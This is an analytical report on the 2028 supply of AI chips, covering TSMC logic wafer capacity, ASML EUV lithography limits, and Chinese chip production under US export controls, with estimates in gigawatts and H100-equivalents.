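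## Logic wafers and the machines that print them

TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all AI chips. Until 2025, AI chip designers could get more dies by outbidding the makers of phone and PC chips for wafers. That became much harder in 2026, because most new AI chips need TSMC's 3 nm production lines, which made little more than a third of its advanced wafers in 2025.

### How a wafer is printed

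A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above them. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the photoresist from a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines wash away part of the photoresist, etch the material underneath and clean the wafer for the next layer. A wafer goes through thousands of these steps. By Patel's figures, a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks, and lithography accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the cost of an advanced logic chip.

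About 20 of the 70 layers have the finest patterns, and factories print these with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Inside the machine, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors then focus the light on the wafer.

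The machine can print only one reticle, 26 by 33 millimetres, at a time, so it repeats the pattern dozens of times to cover a wafer. Each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, or the connections between layers fail. Each pass of a whole wafer through the machine counts as one exposure, and a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures.

### Why a new factory takes years

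A chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to Patel, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. The factory needs cleanrooms and machines for every step, and many of those machines have long waiting lists. ASML takes many months to build and test each EUV machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer on several planes, then reassemble it and test it again.

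TSMC can move faster on a site it already uses. In October 2026 it decided to add another 3 nm factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. But logic factories, like memory factories, take several quarters to reach full output, so factories begun in 2027 will add almost nothing to the chip supply in 2028.

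### From surplus to shortage

TSMC made about 1.28 million 3 nm wafers and 2.17 million 5 nm wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The estimate is based on TSMC's revenue and assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and slightly less for a 5 nm one. The main AI chip designers used only about 11 to 12 per cent of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2024 and 2025.

AI designers got most of their chips from TSMC's 5 nm lines, including Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses an improved version that TSMC calls 4 nm. The next generation, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3, uses 3 nm. Patel said Apple had taken the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025. AI designers therefore needed a large share of a smaller supply, most of which already went to phone chips.

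Apple's move to 2 nm frees some of its 3 nm wafers, and higher memory prices may reduce the number of phones it sells. But AI companies can gain from this only once. Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer, and Patel argued that phone and PC makers have little capacity left to give up.

TSMC has described the shortage in increasingly strong terms. In January 2026 its managers said that its wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In June Wei called growth in demand "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July an analyst asked him whether demand for 3 nm and newer wafers exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50 per cent. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October he said he couldn't tell whether the gap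 would widen or narrow, because customers were still raising their requests as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

These requests probably overstate what customers will eventually buy. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several AI companies may each be requesting chips for business they all plan to win. TSMC therefore makes its own lower estimate and sends staff to check whether data centres are ready for the chips. Output has risen fast, but the shortage continues. The revenue shares that 郑 reports imply that TSMC made roughly 600,000 to 650,000 3 nm wafers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025, though part of that increase may reflect higher prices rather than more wafers.

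### Who gets the wafers

Nvidia has the largest allocation because it ordered early. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to take more than 70 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2027. That share includes GPUs as well as server processors and most of its network chips, which Nvidia is also moving to 3 nm. Patel said Nvidia committed to orders it couldn't cancel, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon did.

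Google was slower to see how many chips it would need. According to Patel, it raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. Demand for Google's own models then jumped, but when it asked for more chips, TSMC was sold out and could offer only 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. Patel said he reconstructed this from supply-chain data, so the details are less certain than the shortage itself.

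According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give new capacity to server processors over AI chips, because it expects the server processor business to grow more steadily. Amazon, for example, finds it easier to get wafers for its Graviton processors than for its Trainium AI chips. In September 2026, Chen reported that Amazon was getting more 3 nm capacity for its AI chips too, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated the allocation.

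### TSMC's spending and new factories

TSMC raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. It said 70 to 80 per cent of this, or $42–51 billion, would go to advanced chip production. Some of the increase only covers higher machine prices. For 2027, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张.

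Most of this money will go into factories that open too late to help much in 2028. The 3 nm programme that TSMC described in October includes four of them:

| New 3 nm factory | Planned start of production | Likely contribution to chips sold in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Near full output |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Most of full output |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 | Small |
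| Japan, second factory | 2028 | Very small |

TSMC is also converting machines from 5 nm to 3 nm production and trying to get more wafers from existing lines. Building four more 3 nm factories is a considerable change for the company, which until recently didn't usually expand a chip generation after reaching its planned capacity.

TSMC's 2 nm lines entered mass production at the end of 2025 and supplied 8 per cent of its wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The company expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027. Earlier in 2026 it had forecast that 2 nm capacity would grow by about 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028, and 3 nm and 5 nm capacity by 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei said in July that TSMC had since enlarged its plans.

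A shortage of machines could hold these plans back. In July TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. By October he said the supply of machines was tight, although TSMC left its spending plan for the year unchanged.

### How many wafers a gigawatt needs

Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm and 6,000 of 5 nm. At that rate, all the 3 nm wafers that TSMC made in 2025 would have supplied:

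1,280,000 ÷ 55,000 = about 23 GW

SemiAnalysis's own count of TSMC's output, about 1.19 million wafers, would be enough for just under 22 GW of AI chips. Either figure is well below the 33 GW that the chips sold in 2026 need, even if none of the wafers went to phones. Sales could grow so much in 2026 only because many AI chips still used 5 nm and TSMC made far more 3 nm wafers than in 2025.

By late 2026 TSMC was producing 3 nm wafers at a rate of about 2.4 million a year. If each new factory makes 25,000 wafers a month, the first Tainan factory and the Arizona one would together add as many as 600,000 a year. Converted 5 nm machines, higher productivity and the first wafers from the second Tainan factory might add 400,000 more. That gives about 3.4 million wafers for chips sold in 2028. If 80 per cent of them go to AI data centres, that would be 2.7 million, enough for about 50 GW at Patel's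 rate.

Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is hard to reconstruct from the size of the chips. A gigawatt can power about 230,000 Rubin GPUs, including their servers and cooling. Each GPU has roughly 1,950 square millimetres of logic silicon, so a wafer has room for about 30. The GPUs would need about 8,000 wafers if every die worked, and 16,000 if half of them failed. Either the rest of the 55,000 wafers go to server processors, network switches and other chips in the same data centre, or Patel's figure is too high.

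Past production also points to fewer wafers per gigawatt. AI chips used 12 per cent of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, or about 460,000, and the chips sold that year needed about 16 GW. That is about 29,000 wafers per gigawatt. Epoch AI counted only the wafers used for AI chips, so the number for a whole data centre is higher.

TSMC's revenue implies that a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 50,000 wafers, which is close to Patel's figure. AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue by July 2026, or roughly $13 billion in the second quarter. Statementdog reports that TSMC expected packaging to provide a low-teens percentage of its 2026 revenue. If AI customers paid for nearly all of that packaging, they spent about $8 billion on wafers in the second quarter, enough for about 430,000. The chips made from those wafers went on sale mostly in the third quarter, when the AI chips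 sold needed 8 to 9 GW of power.

The revenue estimate is the most useful for 2028 because it reflects what AI customers recently bought. It could be too high if TSMC counts some server processors and network chips as AI, or if customers were stockpiling chips. A reasonable range is 35,000 to 61,000 wafers per gigawatt, with 50,000 as the best estimate.

### The lithography ceiling

Patel expected the supply of EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. He starts by counting the EUV exposures needed to make a gigawatt of Rubin chips. The 55,000 wafers made at 3 nm need 20 exposures each, or 1.1 million in total. The 5 nm wafers and the 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Memory accounts for most of the additional 900,000, which implies about five exposures per memory wafer.

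An EUV machine processes roughly 75 wafers an hour and works about 90 per cent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 exposures a year

Two million exposures therefore take about 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounded to 3.5. He estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines and ASML would deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade.

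| End of year | Machines delivered that year | Machines in the world | AI chips a year if every machine served AI (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 250–300 | 71–86 |
| 2026 | 70 | 320–370 | 91–106 |
| 2027 | 80 | 400–450 | 114–129 |
| 2030 | About 100 | About 700 | 200 |

The ceiling of 200 GW a year in 2030 is far above current sales. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, which would use about a quarter of that capacity. But Google, Anthropic and others want similar amounts, and making chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers also requires EUV machines.

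The machines delivered by the end of 2027 matter most for 2028, because later ones take months to install and their wafers take months more to become finished chips. Those 400 to 450 machines could supply up to 129 GW if they made only AI chips and the chips used alongside them. If AI gets about half the exposures, similar to its likely share of memory wafers and advanced logic wafers, the limit is about 60 GW.

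The limit rises if chips need fewer wafers than Patel thought. If a gigawatt takes 35,000 logic wafers instead of 61,000, it needs about 1.5 million exposures instead of 2 million, and half the machines could supply around 80 GW. Lithography therefore shows whether chipmakers have enough machines to expand as fast as they plan, but it isn't an independent check on the number of wafers per gigawatt, because the limit depends on that number.

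### Can ASML make more machines?

ASML's plans are more ambitious than Patel's forecast. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. If these increases apply to EUV machines and output was 70 in 2026, ASML would make about 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for the end of the decade two years early.

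The effect on 2028 would be small. Eleven more machines in 2027 would support about 3 GW, or half that if AI gets half the exposures. The extra machines built in 2028 would mostly raise chip production in 2029 and after.

In October 2026, ASML said that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (trend, *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal*, 2026).

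Parts are one reason ASML can't expand quickly. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, the German company Zeiss makes the most important optics, and in Connecticut, ASML builds the stage that moves the mask. Patel thought that each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 70 machines a year takes about 1,260 mirrors. Each mirror has many extremely thin, uniform coatings, and a small defect can make it useless. He guessed that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing this work, all of them highly specialised. Zeiss can't double that workforce quickly, and many of ASML's more than 10,000 other suppliers can't quickly double theirs.

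Faster machines are a more promising source of extra capacity for 2028. Patel left speed improvements out of his calculation for simplicity, but he said the machines had more than doubled in capability since the early models and that ASML was raising the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Brighter light exposes each part of a wafer in less time. Chipmakers can fit some improvements to machines they already own, and ASML's chief executive said this upgrade business had grown surprisingly strongly in the third quarter. If the average machine is 10 to 20 per cent faster in 2028 than Patel assumed, the limit rises from 60 GW to between 66 and 72 GW.

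High-NA, ASML's newest type of EUV machine, won't affect TSMC's output in 2028 because TSMC doesn't plan to start using it until 2030, when Wei expects it to be mature and cheap enough. It prints finer patterns but covers only half the area in one exposure, which is a drawback for large AI dies.

### Older factories

Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips without EUV by using older lithography machines. Patel's interviewer suggested returning to 7 nm factories if EUV machines ran short. He pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as a newer Blackwell chip. Since part of Blackwell's advantage came from better design, a new 7 nm chip could perhaps do considerably better than the A100.

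Patel replied that peak speed understates the difference, because large AI models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and roughly a tenth of that between racks. An older process puts less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to move over the slower connections. He said Blackwell can be 20 times as fast as Hopper at running some models, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

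That comparison doesn't fully support his conclusion. Hopper and Blackwell are both made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, so the 20-fold difference must come mostly from design and networking. Designers could use some of those improvements at 7 nm. Patel accepted this but said other improvements would not carry over.

Using older factories to make AI chips by 2028 has two larger disadvantages. Designers would need time to develop a modern 7 nm chip, and no large American AI company is known to be developing one. Each chip would also need HBM and packaging, which are scarce. If a 7 nm chip does a third as much work with the same memory and package, using it would make those shortages worse. Older factories are more useful for taking over other products from advanced lines. TSMC is already shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to free advanced capacity.

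### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only companies besides TSMC, outside China, that could make advanced AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. Even if TSMC's rivals doubled their output, the world would have only about a tenth more of these wafers.

Wei told analysts that changing manufacturer takes about five years. The designer has to learn the new process, make test chips, adapt its product and wait while the manufacturer prepares capacity. Wei has an interest in making the switch sound difficult, and a company that has already begun could finish sooner. SemiWiki reports that Samsung has apparently solved its problem with faulty chips at 5 nm and 4 nm, which makes it a more realistic choice for older designs.

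Intel and Samsung could free capacity at TSMC for AI chips by making some of Apple's phone chips. Patel said that Apple was talking to other manufacturers because it was losing capacity at TSMC. Such a shift might add a few gigawatts of AI chips by 2028.

Elon Musk's companies plan to build their own chip factory, Terafab, in Texas. TSMC is considering working with the project, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory, and the two sides had not reached an agreement by October. Terafab is therefore unlikely to supply many chips in 2028.

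### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Chipmakers have less to gain from expansion than the AI companies that want it. At Patel's prices, the EUV machines for a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs $32 billion to $50 billion. ASML would benefit from making more machines, but the data-centre company stands to earn far more from them. Patel said ASML has raised its prices no faster than its machines have improved, although customers have no other supplier. ASML's gross margin was 57.5 per cent in the third quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), compared with TSMC's 66.4 per cent.

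Suppliers also remember earlier booms that ended in overcapacity. A factory costs billions before it produces any wafers and remains expensive when half of it is idle. A company that builds too much can therefore lose money for years, which is worse than missing some profit by building too little.

This caution accumulates along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for computing power, Nvidia orders chips for somewhat less than they ask for, and TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each plan for less again. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each reduce the forecast they receive by a tenth, Zeiss prepares for only about two thirds of the original demand. Patel said many suppliers had repeatedly called his forecasts too high and, when the forecasts proved right, said the same about the next year's.

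Suppliers became less cautious during 2026. TSMC raised its spending plans, ASML kept looking for ways to expand, and customers offered to place orders further in advance. But because a new factory takes years to build, decisions made before this change will largely determine the number of wafers in 2028.

### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. A war or blockade could stop production, and an earthquake or power shortage could interrupt it. In January 2026, when an analyst asked whether electricity would limit AI, TSMC's managers said their first concern was Taiwan's own power supply.

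The estimates for packaging, memory and logic all assume that Taiwan keeps producing. If its factories stopped at the beginning of 2028, the world would gain few new chips that year. In the scenario where sales double each year, the stock would stay near 120 million H100e through 2028 instead of growing to 250 million.

TSMC's American factories could replace only a small part of the loss. If the new 3 nm factory in Arizona made 25,000 wafers a month, that would be enough for about 6 GW of AI chips a year, assuming 50,000 wafers per gigawatt. TSMC's own packaging plant there won't open until 2029, so until then most of these wafers will probably go to Taiwan for packaging. Arizona therefore gives little protection in 2028, even if the factory opens on time.

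The situation should improve after that. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. It plans at least four more factories there for chips and packaging but gave no firm schedule. It is also considering sites in Texas and expects to eventually make a significant share of its 2 nm wafers in the United States. But most of the factories it plans for the next few years are in Taiwan.

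### What logic would allow in 2028

TSMC's output of 2 nm wafers also has to be estimated from revenue. If a wafer sells for about $30,000, TSMC made roughly 100,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and perhaps 300,000 to 350,000 over the year. Growth of 70 per cent a year would raise annual output to about 900,000 in 2028, and TSMC's larger plans could raise it to a million. According to Patel, 2 nm was suitable only for phone chips in early 2026, so AI will probably use a minority of these wafers.

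Output of 5 nm wafers should fall from about 2.4 million a year to 2 million as TSMC converts machines to 3 nm. Some AI companies will still buy older designs or use these wafers for network chips.

| Generation | TSMC wafers for chips sold in 2028 (million) | Share going to AI data centres | Wafers for AI (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 1.0 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 3 nm | 3.4 | 80% | 2.7 |
| 5 nm | 2.0 | 25% | 0.5 |
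| Total | 6.4 | 55% | 3.5 |

At 50,000 wafers per gigawatt, 3.5 million wafers would supply 70 GW. Patel's higher rate gives 57 GW, and a rate of 35,000 gives 100 GW. AI's share of the wafers matters less. If AI got 65 per cent of 3 nm wafers instead of 80 per cent, the estimate would fall by about 10 GW. A six-month delay at both the Tainan and Arizona factories would lower it by about 5 GW.

The best estimate is that logic wafers will allow 70 GW of AI chips in 2028, with a range of 50 to 100 GW. That is the same as the estimate for memory and 10 GW below the one for packaging.

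## China's own chips and the effect of export controls

Companies in China increasingly make AI chips without TSMC or the three large memory makers. The United States bars those suppliers from selling Chinese companies the most advanced parts, and the Chinese government wants to stop depending on American chips. Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of the logic dies, and the memory maker CXMT has begun to produce HBM.

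### The controls in force

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply, most recently the H20. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 too. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

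In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Levi Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $26,000 each, that is roughly 90,000 H200s, or 2 per cent of the computing power Nvidia sold that quarter.

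Nvidia may not ship any more US-approved AI chips to China for some time. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive a few days earlier, said the company was no longer shipping them there, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. China had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

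Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent banned chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, converted from the government's own unit as given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

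Export controls have covered HBM since December 2024. The most important restriction on chipmaking equipment is the one on advanced lithography machines, including all of ASML's EUV machines. Other tools are easier to get. For example, Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines that bond dies on top of each other, but not the American machines that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM.

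### China's part of the world stock

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and have to cross a border. China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18 per cent, because many of its chips are weak. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, from an average of 72 per cent since 2022.

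Adding up the sources of China's chips gives a similar share. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories, including about 220,000 from H20s. Smuggling added an estimated 660,000, bringing the total to about 1.9 million, or a little over 9 per cent of the world's 20 million.

The smuggling estimate is the least certain part. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100e. The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers that employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly sent to a front company. Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, allowed for false allegations, and arrived at 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's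 grey market by their likely sales and got 700,000. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could have supplied from a fifth to more than half of China's computing power.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on the smuggling estimate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia alone would then account for a large part of the estimate, although some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

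China probably had 3 to 4 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The lower figure starts with the 1.9 million it had at the end of 2025 and adds nine months of domestic output, the licensed H200s and smuggling at its 2025 rate. The upper figure is 10 per cent of the world stock. By then Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

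These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are counted in the countries where they are located. Nobody has published a reliable total for these rented chips, but the number is probably large. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, Technopolis News reports. At late-2026 prices, that revenue would buy 2 to 3 million H100e, though some of the lost sales would be to customers with no link to China.

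Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States will have 6 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use at home and abroad. If the US government strictly enforced the rules on rental and smuggling and stopped licensing H200s, the United States would have 12 times as much. If the American total is the same in both cases, the stricter policy would halve the computing power available to Chinese firms.

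### Logic dies without EUV

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns with older lithography tools, using several exposures where TSMC needs one. This takes longer, costs more and makes defects more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production, an advanced 7 nm process called N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the 3 nm TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase its density by only about 20 per cent, and Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) forecasts that SMIC will stay at 5 nm class or older until at least the end of the decade.

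SMIC doesn't publish its yields. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, 18 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025 would be intact, compared with 35 per cent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its Ascend 950 of 2026. Each chip has two dies. The 950's dies are probably smaller because of the move to SMIC, since TSMC made many of the dies for the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

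Even with poor yields, SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei has memory for. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, so a 35 per cent yield gives about 50 good ones. With two dies per chip, 20,000 wafers a month would make 6 million chips a year, four times Huawei's expected output in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older forecast, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, although part of that goes to phone chips and other designers.

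### Memory from stockpiles and from CXMT

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the months before the 2024 controls took effect. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million chips. Huawei used much of it in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported as Huawei's own expectation. Only about a sixth of them use Chinese HBM:

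| Chip | Source of memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory similar to that in phones, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

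The 950PR is designed for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's text. That stage needs a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth, so Huawei can save its HBM for other work.

CXMT's HBM production is expanding quickly from a very low level. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers take more. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

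### Why analysts differ

Forecasts of Chinese AI chip output vary mainly because some analysts calculate it from SMIC's wafer supply and others from the supply of HBM. Wafer-based estimates allow for many millions of chips, far more than HBM-based estimates do. Epoch AI's HBM-based approach is more convincing for the years to 2028, because Huawei would be unlikely to put slower memory in half its chips if it had enough HBM.

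Analysts also disagree about which chips count as Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is plausible if the increase starts from the 120,000 H100e made with Chinese HBM, but not if it starts from all 880,000.

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to reach 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory speed, three times the figure for computing power. Software is a further disadvantage for Huawei. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it failed to complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

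### Do the controls reduce the world total?

While parts are scarce, most chips that Nvidia can't sell to China go to other customers instead. Kress said that demand for newer chips such as Rubin would make up for revenue lost under the November rule. US policy rests on the same assumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, exporters applying for H200 licences must show that the sales won't reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. The rising American share in early 2026 is also consistent with this, although American companies' spending would have raised it anyway.

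The controls on HBM may even increase the world's computing power slightly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of HBM in 2026 and will get 9 times as much in 2028. If SK Hynix or Samsung could sell HBM to Huawei, less would be left for chips that get more computing power from each gigabyte.

However, parts have not always been interchangeable. The surplus of older CoWoS packaging in mid-2025 came soon after the H20 ban, so some of the H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell probably did reduce the total. Any such loss was small, since a million H20s are equivalent to only 150,000 H100e.

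Equipment controls are more likely to reduce the world total, because they slow factories that would add to the supply of memory and logic. The effect by 2028 is still modest. If CXMT were a year further ahead with HBM, Chinese designers could make roughly 1 million more H100e in 2027. That is less than 1 per cent of the world's stock at the end of that year, assuming world sales double. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, long argued that controls on chips speed up China's own industry. If he is right, this would offset part of the loss. China's refusal of H200s suggests that its government would have supported domestic chips even without the controls.

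Until suppliers have spare capacity, the controls mainly change who gets the chips, and their net effect on the total is probably no more than 1 or 2 per cent in either direction. If demand weakens enough to create spare capacity, the controls would reduce the total, because nobody else would take the chips that Chinese customers would have bought. The 2 to 3 million H100e implied by Jefferies' forecast would be 3 to 5 per cent of world sales in 2027 if those sales double.

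### What Chinese production could add by the end of 2028

Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's AI computing power, so all Chinese designers together should produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Output could fall in 2027, when the stockpiled HBM is gone and CXMT is still expanding. The size of the fall depends on whether Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory. Its published plans don't include any, but it could change those plans in a shortage.

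Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs 81,000 H100e of Ascend chips on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.5 kW per H100e once cooling is included. That is more than twice what Nvidia's chips need. The power figures below use this ratio and assume that efficiency improves by 20 per cent a year, less than Nvidia's 30 per cent because SMIC's process will hardly change.

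| Memory available after 2026 | Output in 2027 (million H100e) | Output in 2028 (million H100e) | Total, 2026 to 2028 (million H100e) | Power for 2028 chips (GW) | Power for 2026 to 2028 chips (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Also slower memory for 750,000 chips a year | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Slower memory for 1.5 million chips a year, and smuggled HBM equal to Huawei's Chinese supply | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 7 | 13 |

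In the middle case, which is the most likely, Chinese chips produced from 2026 to 2028 would make up less than 2 per cent of a world stock of 250 million H100e. The highest case adds less to the world total than to China's, because the smuggled HBM would otherwise have gone into other companies' chips.

The best estimate of Chinese production for 2028 is 2.2 million H100e, or 4 GW, with a range of 2.5 to 10 GW. The top of the range assumes the highest output and no improvement in efficiency. Chinese production adds to the 70 GW that memory and logic wafers would each allow, because those estimates left out Chinese factories.

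## Electricity and data-centre construction

The supplies of memory and logic wafers would each allow enough AI chips in 2028 to require about 70 GW of data-centre capacity. Companies opened well under half that capacity in 2026. Builders can finish a data centre much faster than TSMC can finish a factory, but in the United States, where most AI chips go, getting electricity to the site often takes longer than constructing the building.

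### From empty land to first computation

A developer looks for land near a source of power, usually a strong part of the grid or a gas pipeline. It asks the local utility for a connection and orders the equipment with the longest waiting times, such as the transformers that lower the grid's voltage to a level the site can use. Builders clear the land and put up the building. Electricians and plumbers then fit the power distribution and cooling, and technicians bring in, wire together and test the racks of servers.

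| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Land and first site work | Months, or almost none if the company buys an existing building |
| Grid connection for a very large site | Several years |
| Transformers for the substation | 2 to 4 years from order |
| Building | 12 to 18 months |
| Cooling, wiring and first racks | About 5 months after the roof is finished |
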